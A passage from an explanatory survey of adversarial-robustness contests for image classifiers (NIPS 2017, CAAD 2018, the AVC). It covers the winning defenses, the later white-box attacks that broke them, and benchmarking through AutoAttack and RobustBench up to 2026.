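|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 73.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 49.4% | 31.1% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered natural accuracy by about 4 points and boundary error by more than 22. The next increase lowered accuracy by another 5 points and boundary error by 11. Being able to adjust this tradeoff suited the AVC, whose scoring let teams give up some accuracy on unaltered photographs in return for robustness on the rest.

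For its entry, Petuum-CMU trained three networks separately and summed their logits, weighting the ResNet-152 by a half and the other two by a quarter each. The team reports beating the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The official score was a median, so the winning margin may be different, unless the team used "mean" loosely to refer to the official score. The organisers' chapter confirms that the team came first but gives no scores.

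### How Wilson used examples from other networks

Wilson trained its networks on two kinds of adversarial examples. The first came from PGD with a random start, run against the network being trained with a budget of 4 and steps of size 1. The second came from three other networks: a VGG11, an Inception v4 and the ordinary ResNet-18 the organisers supplied.

This second kind of example comes from ensemble adversarial training, for which Tramèr and colleagues had used attacks of at most two steps. Wilson instead used an iterative attack that stopped early. The team first trained a defended model on PGD examples alone. It then changed each image by following the gradients of the other three networks, and stopped as soon as the defended model mislabelled the image.

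With early stopping, images near the decision boundary received smaller changes than images farther from it. In Brendel and colleagues, the team calls this detail essential and reports that none of the many versions of the attack it tried without early stopping improved the defense. The team's explanation is only an intuition that a fixed number of steps probably makes some examples too weak to teach the network anything and others stronger than necessary.

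Wilson also developed what it calls mutual adversarial training, in which several networks learn together. One network receives an adversarial image while the others receive the clean version, and training penalises the difference between their answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{p}_{-i}(x)\;\|\;p_i(x^{adv})\big)$$

Here p_i is the set of probabilities from the network under attack, p̄_{−i} is the average of the other networks' probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The networks take turns being attacked. Like the second term of TRADES, this penalises a gap between the answers for a clean and an altered image, but the answer for the clean image comes from the other networks. The technique gave promising results on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet, so it probably contributed little to the team's second place.

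The final entry combined three networks, two of which had gone through mutual training. The team says combining them mainly helped restore accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training had reduced.

### How JeromeR trained on the nearest adversarial example

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann trained their network on images just past the decision boundary. To find these images, they needed an attack fast enough to run throughout training that looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image.

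The best existing attack of this kind, by Carlini and Wagner, was too slow. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a measure of how far the image is from being misclassified. The attack fails if the constant is too small, and changes the image more than necessary if it is too large. The best value varies widely. On handwritten digits, Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of more than 65,000 to one. The attack therefore has to search for a suitable constant for each image.

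Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) avoids the constant by handling the direction of the change and its length separately. For a non-targeted attack, each step works as follows:

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)\rVert_2}, \qquad x_k = x + \epsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_k}{\lVert \delta_k\rVert_2}$$

$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x_{k-1} \text{ is misclassified} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

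The gradient determines only the direction of the change, δ. The attack sets the length, ε, based only on whether the last attempt succeeded, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. It also keeps pixel values within their valid range and returns the smallest change that worked.

Suppose γ is 0.05, the length starts at 1, and the decision boundary in the current direction is 1.08 away. The attack fails at 1.05 and succeeds at 1.1025, then fails at 1.047 and succeeds at 1.0997. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly approach 1.08. Meanwhile, the gradient may turn the change towards a closer part of the boundary.

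Against an ordinary Inception v3, the Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours to process 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a mean distance of 0.469. DDN with 100 steps took less than 10 minutes, with a mean distance of 0.383. It failed on 0.4% of the photographs, but with 300 steps it succeeded on all of them.

The team trained the classifier to minimise its loss on the adversarial images DDN found. PGD training looks for the image with the highest loss anywhere within the budget, which may be far past the decision boundary, whereas DDN training uses the nearest adversarial image and pushes the boundary back at that point. If that image was more than 2.0 away from the original in L2 distance, the program reduced the change to 2.0. The contest entry was a single ResNeXt-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with this method for nine passes over Tiny ImageNet.

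Of the three teams, only JeromeR trained entirely on changes limited by L2 distance, the measure the AVC used for scoring. Petuum-CMU's published algorithm takes signed steps, as attacks with a limit per pixel value do, and Wilson's PGD examples changed each value by at most 4. Wilson's limit was still comparable to JeromeR's L2 limit of 2.0, since changing all 12,288 values by 4 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74 on the contest's scale. The ranking doesn't show which kind of training works better, because the first two teams each combined three networks and JeromeR used only one.

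### Whether the winners used ensemble adversarial training

Brunner and colleagues wrote that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". They learned this through personal correspondence, before most teams had published their methods.

The published accounts support the second half of the remark, since none of the top three defenses cleaned the image or its features before classifying it. The first half fits only Wilson, the one team that reports training its defense on examples made on other networks. Petuum-CMU combined several adversarially trained networks but trained each independently on its own examples, which is a different method despite the similar name. JeromeR used ensemble adversarial training for two of the networks in its attack, not for its defense. The remark could still be right about the top five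 if the fourth and fifth entries both used the method.

### Attackers with a similar network

An adversarially trained network can benefit from secrecy in a contest, even though adversarial training hides nothing from an attacker who can compute the network's gradients. Attacks transfer best between networks with similar weaknesses, and adversarial training changes a network's weaknesses. The network may therefore look more robust than it is if attackers have only ordinary networks on which to develop their attacks.

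*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports a test that gives an idea of the size of this effect. The attacker had no access to the target, a TRADES network tested on CIFAR-10, and made adversarial examples on two other networks. The TRADES network classified 88.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 87.6% on examples made on an ordinary network and 70.1% on examples made by the same method on a network with PGD adversarial training.

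CIFAR-10 has ten classes and very small pictures, so the figures may not carry over to ImageNet. But the two contests of 2018 did differ in which networks attackers could practise on. AVC attackers could download an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the organisers, and the leading teams used robust networks of their own to prepare their attacks. In CAAD 2018, the winning attacks of Sharma and colleagues drew on public networks from the previous year. Xie and colleagues published their code only after the contest, so their 50.6% was measured against attackers who could not practise on that network.

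## How the winning defenses fared against attacks designed for them

By the spring of 2018, outside researchers had built attacks for the two leading defenses of the NIPS 2017 contest, and both defenses failed on nearly every image. The CAAD 2018 winner did much better, but its own team ran the test, which was fairly easy on the defender. After the AVC ended, its organisers ran white-box attacks on the three winning defenses.

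### Averaging gradients over random versions of an image

The runner-up of 2017 enlarged each image to a random size and padded it at a random position before passing it to a publicly available network. Xie and colleagues wrote in their paper on this defense that an attack on all 12,528 possible versions was computationally impossible and might not even converge. In their hardest test, the attacker prepared for 21 fixed versions: four sizes in five positions each, plus one that fills the whole frame.

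On new random versions, an ordinary Inception v3 still scored 62.9% under the Carlini and Wagner attack but only 32.8% under FGSM, a cruder attack, with a budget of 10. In a test with only four possible versions, the team designed the Carlini and Wagner attack against three of them, and the network labelled 70.2% of images correctly on the fourth. The team concluded that adversarial examples rarely transfer from one version to another.

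Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, blamed the test instead. They argued that the attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed versions. Their own attack draws new random versions at every step and follows the average of their gradients, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x J(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

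Here t is one random resizing and padding, T is the set of all of them, f is the classifier and k is the number of versions drawn at each step. The first equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The approximation replaces the full average with the average over a small sample.

Suppose five random versions give gradients of 4, −1, 2, −3 and 3 at one pixel. The average is 1, so the attack raises the pixel value. If it used only one version, it would lower the value in two cases out of five. The next step uses five different versions. Over many steps, changes that help on only a few versions tend to cancel out, while changes that help on nearly all of them build up, so the attack never has to handle all 12,528 versions at once.

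Sangxia Huang's 2017 contest attack had already averaged gradients over random transformations, to help his images transfer to other networks. But he had only five seconds per image and could draw only a few transformations at each step. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed.

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8 and a random target label for each image. Because the defense is random, an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten runs. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the classifier gave every image its target label. An image that fooled the classifier on only three-quarters of the random versions would fool it ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so the adversarial examples must have worked on nearly all versions.

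Athalye and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 behind the random step, whereas the contest entry used the adversarially trained network that Tramèr and colleagues had released. The entry also mirrored some of the images and averaged its predictions over 30 versions. Neither addition would help much against this attack, because the attacker can include mirroring among the transformations it averages over, and if nearly every version gets the wrong label, the average of 30 will be wrong too. The stronger network might have forced the attacker to use a larger budget, but without the random step it had scored only 1.9% against its most damaging contest attack, so the entry would very probably have failed as well.

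### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

TSAIL's winning defense of 2017 used a neural network, the denoiser, to estimate the attacker's change and subtract it before classification. In the tests that Liao and colleagues published, the attacks used gradients from the classifier alone, as if the denoiser did not exist. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser D and the classifier f as a single network. By the chain rule, its gradient is

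$$\nabla_x J\big(f(x - D(x)), y\big) = \Big(I - \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = x - D(x)$$

The last factor measures how each pixel of the cleaned image affects the loss. The factor in brackets measures how each pixel of the incoming image affects the cleaned one, both directly (the identity matrix I) and through the denoiser's estimate. Standard software computes the whole product automatically, because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random step.

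Suppose that raising a pixel's value by 1 raises the denoiser's estimate of the noise in that pixel by 0.9. The denoiser subtracts this estimate, so only a tenth of the change survives, and an attack that ignores the denoiser loses most of its effect. But the same increase may also shift the noise estimate for a neighbouring pixel by 0.5, which changes that pixel too. The combined gradient of the denoiser and classifier accounts for both effects.

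Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD on TSAIL's published code and weights. With a budget of 4, the smallest in the 2017 contest, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen label every time. TSAIL had trained the contest version of the denoiser against changes of up to 16. Breaking this defense took less ingenuity than breaking random resizing, because the attacker only had to know that the denoiser was there.

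Athalye and Carlini also objected that Liao and colleagues had tested only against "oblivious" attackers, who don't know about the defense. They wrote that Carlini and Wagner had introduced this category only to describe an extremely weak attacker and to show that some defenses fail even against that attacker. In their view, a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it.

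The contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, while Athalye and Carlini describe an attack on one denoiser in front of a standard classifier. An attacker can compute gradients through an average of four networks as easily as through one. Fooling all four may need a larger change, but the contest allowed changes up to four times the limit Athalye and Carlini used. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work by Warren He and others, which found that combining defenses usually adds little protection beyond that of the strongest one.

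### Breaking both defenses without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested both defenses at about the same time. One of their main tools was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an older optimisation method that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. Let m(x) be the lead of the correct label's logit over that of the strongest wrong label. The attack draws a random pattern v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and compares the lead after adding and after subtracting a small multiple of it:

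$$g = \frac{m(x + \delta v) - m(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\; v$$

For example, if δ is 1 and the lead is 3.2 with the pattern added and 3.6 with it subtracted, the slope is −0.2, so adding more of the pattern should reduce the lead further. One pattern gives very little information about any single pixel, but the attack averages g over many patterns, which mostly cancels the accidental part and leaves the useful part. Averaging also helps when the defense is random. The attack then takes a step that reduces the lead and clips the image to keep it within the budget.

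SPSA needs the model's scores but not its weights or gradients, so it could work against a model that the attacker can only query. However, it uses many queries, because every pattern takes two. With 100 patterns at each of 100 steps, it would need 20,000 queries, 20 times the AVC's limit. The AVC also gave attackers only labels, not the scores that SPSA needs.

The perturbation budget in these ImageNet tests was only 2. The guided denoiser had 75% accuracy against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, about the same as on unaltered photographs. Uesato and colleagues reduced that to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding from 36% to under 1%. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists both among the defenses that the SPSA attack defeated.

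Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's measured and true robustness its obscurity to a given attack. A highly obscure model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. Almost all of the denoiser's apparent robustness was obscurity. Uesato and colleagues still count the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against attackers without access to the model, and refer readers to the NIPS 2017 contest for a comparison under those conditions. The later attacks are compatible with the contest results, since TSAIL's defense could beat the others against uninformed attackers and still have no robustness to an informed one.

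### Filters without a useful gradient

Some contest defenses included steps that gradients cannot pass through. Anil Thomas, who came third in 2017, used JPEG compression among other transformations, and the third-place defense in CAAD 2018 kept only two bits of each pixel value. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its two-bit value unchanged, so the gradient of that step is zero almost everywhere.

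Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the image through the real filter g, but when it computes the gradient, it treats the filter as if it had done nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This works because a filter that preserves the photograph returns an image close to its input. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

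The two-bit filter turns every pixel value from 64 to 127 into 64, so the classifier receives 64 for a pixel with a value of 120. The attack computes the classifier's gradient at 64. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the original value in small steps. The filter's output stays at 64 until the pixel reaches 128, then jumps to 128. Changing the pixel by 8 therefore changes the classifier's input by 64.

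Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression and bit reduction, two of the five transformations proposed as defenses in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They defeated cropping and rescaling by averaging gradients over the random choices, and combined the two methods against transformations that were random and had no gradient. Accuracy with the strongest of the five defenses fell to 0% after a root-mean-square change of about 13 to pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

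These tests covered the kinds of filter used in the contest defenses, but not the entries themselves. The 2018 entry also added random noise and passed the image to five adversarially trained networks, which may have made it somewhat harder to break. But an attacker could deal with both the noise and the filter by combining the two methods in the same way.

### Transfer attacks on the 2017 winners

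TSAIL's defense also failed against some attackers who knew nothing about it. When Xie and colleagues rescored it against the five best attacks of 2017, it classified only 0.04% of images correctly under all five, or about 20 images if they used the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000. Without the two most damaging attacks, the figure was 13.4%. None of these attacks was designed for this defense, so an informed attacker should do at least as well.

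The budget of 32 and the stricter score made conditions much harsher than in the 2017 contest, so these figures don't show how the defense would have done against better attacks under the original rules.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* comes closer to answering that, because it kept the contest's budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Its attack randomly resizes and pads the image at some steps. It uses one random version per step instead of averaging over several, as expectation over transformation does. The test covered reproductions of the top three defenses of 2017 and three public baseline networks. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded. The averages over the three defenses are calculated from the individual results.

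| Attack | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Average, three defenses | Average, with three baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| Momentum (2017 winner) | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| Random resizing | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 68.1% |
| Random resizing and momentum | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% | 73.0% |

The best attack's average success rate of 73.0% overstates the danger to the top defenses because it includes the three baselines. All three were among the eight networks that the attacks used to make their images, so every attack succeeded on them more than 90% of the time. On the three defenses alone, the best attack averaged 51.4%. However, its improvement over the 2017 winning attack was larger on those defenses, at almost 16 points compared with 6.6 overall.

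The random-resizing attack did the most damage to iyswim's defense, which relied on the same operation. Five of the paper's authors had built that defense, so they were well placed to attack it. The eight networks also included the defense's own network, which had been released. This made the test close to an adaptive attack, although the attacker did not compute gradients through the finished defense.

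TSAIL's defense withstood the same attack on 80% of images. This is probably because the team had trained its denoiser on iterative attacks against many networks, and the changes those attacks make look similar to the changes made by an attack that uses random resizing. All three defenses had faced a more damaging attack in the contest, as their worst-case scores show.

### Feature denoising under white-box attack

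Xie and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks behind the CAAD 2018 winner with full white-box access, so PGD could compute its gradients through the denoising blocks. The attack started from a random point, with a budget of 16 and a step size of 1, or 1.6 when it ran for only 10 steps. The table lists the accuracies they reported.

| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
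| ResNet-152 without blocks | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Contest entry (ResNeXt-101) | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

The first two networks differ mainly in the blocks, which raised accuracy by 3.2 points against 10 attack steps and by 3.4 points against 2,000. If the blocks had only slowed the attack, their advantage should have shrunk with more steps. Although the contest entry had a block after every residual block, it did about as well as the ResNet-152 with four blocks against 10 steps and five points worse against 100. The team trained the entry with slightly different settings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra blocks.

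Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defense is only hiding its gradients. One is that single-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Xie and colleagues found the opposite, since PGD, which is iterative, was stronger than single-step FGSM and the other white-box attacks they tried. Another sign is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. The ResNet-152 with four blocks kept 46.4% accuracy against the five transfer attacks at a budget of 32, but only 42.6% against 2,000 steps of white-box PGD at a budget of 16. Access to the weights clearly helped the attacker, as it should when gradients are informative. The attack lowered accuracy little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running it longer would probably not have changed the result much.

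### Random targets made the test easier

In all of these white-box tests, PGD targeted a label chosen at random from the 999 wrong ImageNet labels. The defense was scored on whether it still returned the correct label, not on whether the attack reached its target.

An attacker who only wants an error can choose the easiest wrong label. For a picture of a German shepherd, this may be another breed of dog, while a random target is more likely to be something different, such as a teapot. If changes within the allowed limit could make a classifier mistake a picture for any of 5 similar categories but none of the other 994, a non-targeted attack should succeed, but a random target would be one of the 5 only about once in 200 attempts. In the other cases, the targeted attack might still cause an error, but only by accident.

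Researchers used random targets on ImageNet because, as Athalye and colleagues note, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, and an attack has to do more to produce a chosen label. A high success rate with random targets is therefore strong evidence against a defense. But non-targeted attacks are harder to withstand, they add, so high accuracy under random targets is weaker evidence in a defense's favor. The 0% accuracy they measured for random resizing is therefore more conclusive than the 42.6% for feature denoising.

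The team had also trained the networks on PGD with random targets, so the test used the same kind of attack as the training. A non-targeted attack would probably have lowered the accuracies, perhaps by a lot. Still, the defense kept much of its accuracy in a type of test that reduced the accuracy of both leading 2017 defenses to zero, even with smaller attack budgets.

### How adversarial logit pairing failed

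Xie and colleagues compared their results with adversarial logit pairing, which they treated as the previous best defense on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, claimed the best accuracy yet under both white-box and black-box attack. Kurakin and Goodfellow had organised the NIPS 2017 contest, and the AVC used a ResNet-50 with this form of training as one of its baseline models. The method trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version:

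$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[J_\theta(x, y) + \lambda\, d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x^{adv})\big)\Big]$$

Here d measures the distance between the two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy with a budget of 16 and random targets.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the evaluation code released with the defense. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets, it produced the target label on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. A non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

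Plots of the loss around individual images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. PGD therefore needed more steps to succeed, and a short attack had made the defended network look robust. With enough steps, the network proved no more robust than one with ordinary training at a budget of 16.

The defense's developers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues had tested the ImageNet models in the public code. They did not test the AVC's baseline, which classified Tiny ImageNet pictures, so the baseline's robustness remains uncertain.

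They also listed differences between logit pairing and standard adversarial training that might explain the failure. Logit pairing applies the classification loss to unaltered images, and it was trained with targeted attacks instead of a search for the worst permitted image. The team that won CAAD 2018 also used random targets in training, but it trained only on altered images, made with 30 steps, and tested two of its networks against 2,000-step attacks. The AVC's winning method, TRADES, also applies the classification loss to unaltered images, yet a wide ResNet trained with it reached 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step white-box attack with a budget of about 8. Neither feature alone, then, seems enough to make a defense collapse.

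### White-box attacks on the AVC's winners

After the AVC, Brendel and colleagues ran white-box tests in which the three winning defenses kept their advantage over the two baselines, an ordinary ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 with logit pairing, only "to a small extent". They graph the results but do not discuss how the three winners ranked against each other.

The winning defenses had no filter or random step in front of the classifier, so standard attacks could use their gradients directly. The winners' small remaining lead under these attacks suggests that much of their advantage in the contest came from being hard to attack with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Their adversarial training still seems to have provided some robustness that did not depend on keeping the model secret.

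The winners' lead over the logit-pairing baseline may be understated. If the baseline resembled the ImageNet models that Engstrom and colleagues broke, a white-box attack with too few steps would have made it look more robust than it was. This problem does not affect the comparison with the ordinary ResNet-18.

### Contest results beside the later tests

The table lists each defense's contest result next to the most damaging informed attack described above. For random resizing and padding, that attack reduced accuracy to exactly zero.

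| Defense | Contest result | Result under informed attack | Conditions of the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, guided denoiser | NIPS 2017: 1st, 95.3% average | 0% accuracy | Budget 2; denoiser as published, not the four-part entry |
| iyswim, random resizing and padding | NIPS 2017: 2nd, 92.4% average | 0.0% accuracy | Budget 8, random targets; ordinary Inception v3 instead of the released network |
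| Xie and colleagues, feature denoising | CAAD 2018: 1st, 50.6% all-or-nothing | 40.4% accuracy | Budget 16, random targets, 100 steps; contest entry, tested by its authors |
| Petuum-CMU, Wilson and JeromeR, adversarial training | AVC: 1st, 2nd and 3rd by median L2 distance | Slightly more robust than the baselines | Four gradient-based attacks; contest entries |
| Adversarial logit pairing | AVC: unranked baseline | 0.1% accuracy | Budget 16, non-targeted; ImageNet models, not the AVC's |

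Results are comparable only within a single contest. One contest averaged over 145 attacks, many of them weak, another used an all-or-nothing score at twice the maximum budget, and the AVC measured distances on much smaller images. Subtracting a defense's later accuracy from its contest score is also misleading. For feature denoising, this gives a drop of about 10 points, but the contest allowed changes of up to 32, while the white-box test allowed only 16.

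An adversarial example within a budget of 2 is also within any larger budget, so the published denoiser would have had no accuracy against an informed attacker at any budget used in the 2017 contest. Likewise, feature denoising could have been at most 40.4% accurate on the same images at the CAAD 2018 budget of 32. Its accuracy could be much lower, since a non-targeted attacker with that budget could use every change PGD found and many others.

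## Rankings based on fixed white-box attacks

Researchers tested the contest winners with different budgets, step counts and target labels, so the results do not form a ranking. The settings also mattered a great deal. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, looked robust against a short attack but failed against a longer one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every defense. Rankings of robust image classifiers are now usually based on this set of attacks, called AutoAttack.

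### AutoAttack's four attacks

The first attack, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. A badly chosen step size can make a weak defense look strong, and researchers testing their own defense have little reason to keep looking for a better step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. With a budget of 8 and 100 steps, for example, the step size starts at 16 and drops to 8 at the first check if only 12 of the first 22 steps have raised the loss. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

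The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defender can cause this just by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of differences between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

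Here z_correct is the logit of the correct label, z_wrong is the highest logit of any wrong label, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −0.5. Logits of 1,000, 700 and 400 also give a loss of −0.5, but the gradient of the usual loss would be zero at those logits.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and targets, one at a time, the nine wrong labels that the model scores highest. This avoids the weakness in the white-box tests of feature denoising, where the attack targeted one label chosen at random from the 999 wrong labels.

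The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking has stopped the other three. It makes random changes and keeps or discards them based on the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. CAAD 2018 apparently scored defenses by the same rule, but its 48 attackers could not see the defenses. Three of AutoAttack's attacks, by contrast, use the defended model's gradients.

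### How TRADES fared

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The table shows the accuracy of five of these models under each attack and under all four together. The first two use TRADES and DDN training, the methods behind the first- and third-place entries in the AVC's defense track. All the models except the ImageNet baseline classify CIFAR-10 images.

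| Model | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| DDN training (L2 budget) | 66.59% | 66.44% | 66.74% | 76.99% | 66.44% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet baseline, budget 4 | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.38% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
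| A 2020 defense by Pang and others | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

TRADES lost 3.35 points of accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 7.9 out of 255. The DLR attack accounted for all but 0.02 points of that loss, with the other three attacks removing the rest. DDN training lost just over a point. The claims made for both training methods were therefore nearly right. The networks were larger than the AVC's and the images were smaller, so these figures do not give the accuracy of the contest entries.

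The last two rows show why AutoAttack needs several kinds of attack. Pang's defense would have seemed almost unbreakable if tested only with Auto-PGD using the usual loss, but two of the other attacks succeeded on every image. FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, while Square Attack was the most effective against it.

### RobustBench's admission rules

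RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020. It ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or by their lower accuracy under a stronger attack if someone has found one.

Four fixed attacks cannot cope with every design, so RobustBench restricts the designs. According to a copy of the project's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a model must meet three conditions:

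1. Its gradients with respect to the image are in general not zero.
2. It contains no randomness.
3. It does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

The maintainers argue that defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defenses with a provable guarantee.

Several of the best defenses of 2017 would break these rules. The second rule, which the AVC also had, excludes iyswim's random resizing and Rafael Moraes's random perturbation. Anil Thomas's defense would probably break the first because it uses JPEG compression. The two-bit filter with noise that came third in CAAD 2018 would break both.

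Defenses that use randomness can still be tested. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to random defenses by averaging 20 gradients at each step, much as the attack on iyswim's method had done. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than the published figure, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

TSAIL's denoiser, the 2017 winner, would be eligible for the RobustBench leaderboard because it breaks none of the three rules. It would rank at or near the bottom, though, since the ImageNet ranking uses a budget of 4, at which Athalye and Carlini had reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0%. Yerkebulan Berdibekov's median filter would probably be eligible too, since the median of four values is the average of the middle two, and the gradient can pass through those.

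RobustBench also has a column that marks entries for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. The maintainers particularly invite outside researchers to attack these models with their own methods.

### The leaderboards in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 30 robust models in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, with an average accuracy of 46.69% under AutoAttack. The best model, a large vision transformer (Swin-L) with an added component called MeanSparse, scores 62.12%. In 2020, the one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget scored 27.6%.

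Large networks with adversarial training hold the top places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the Swin-L without MeanSparse became robust through 300 passes over the training data, with a three-step PGD attack and a budget of 4. The winner of CAAD 2018 had trained for 110 passes against a 30-step attack with a budget of 16. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, the Swin-L labels 79.7% correctly when they are unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The 62.3% figure is not comparable with the contest winner's 40.4%, because a budget of 4 is much easier to withstand than one of 16.

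On unaltered images, the robust models in Bunzel's ImageNet ranking are still on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 from the CAAD 2018 team lost 16.6 points, though again with a larger budget.

In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, TRADES ranks 67th among 98 defended models. The leader, with 73.71%, is a much larger network that also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The original PGD adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, with the same architecture as the TRADES model, scores 44.04%, nine points lower than TRADES. The objective that won the AVC therefore seems to have improved on PGD adversarial training, though later models have overtaken it. The board does not record training objectives, so it does not show how many of those later models use a similar one.

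None of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries cleans the image before classifying it. MeanSparse, the one most similar to feature denoising, removes small variations from the features inside an adversarially trained network.

Models with strong white-box scores also seem to resist transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks on leading ImageNet defenses. Even with an adversarially trained surrogate, the best attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against a robust Swin-L. The 2017 contest had shown that a defense can do well against transfer attacks without being robust to white-box attacks, but inferring transfer robustness from white-box robustness looks much safer.

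The rankings are no longer changing quickly. The newest models on the CIFAR-10 board date from 2024, and Ecosyste.ms lists March 2025 as the date of the last change to the project's code.

### White-box contests after 2018

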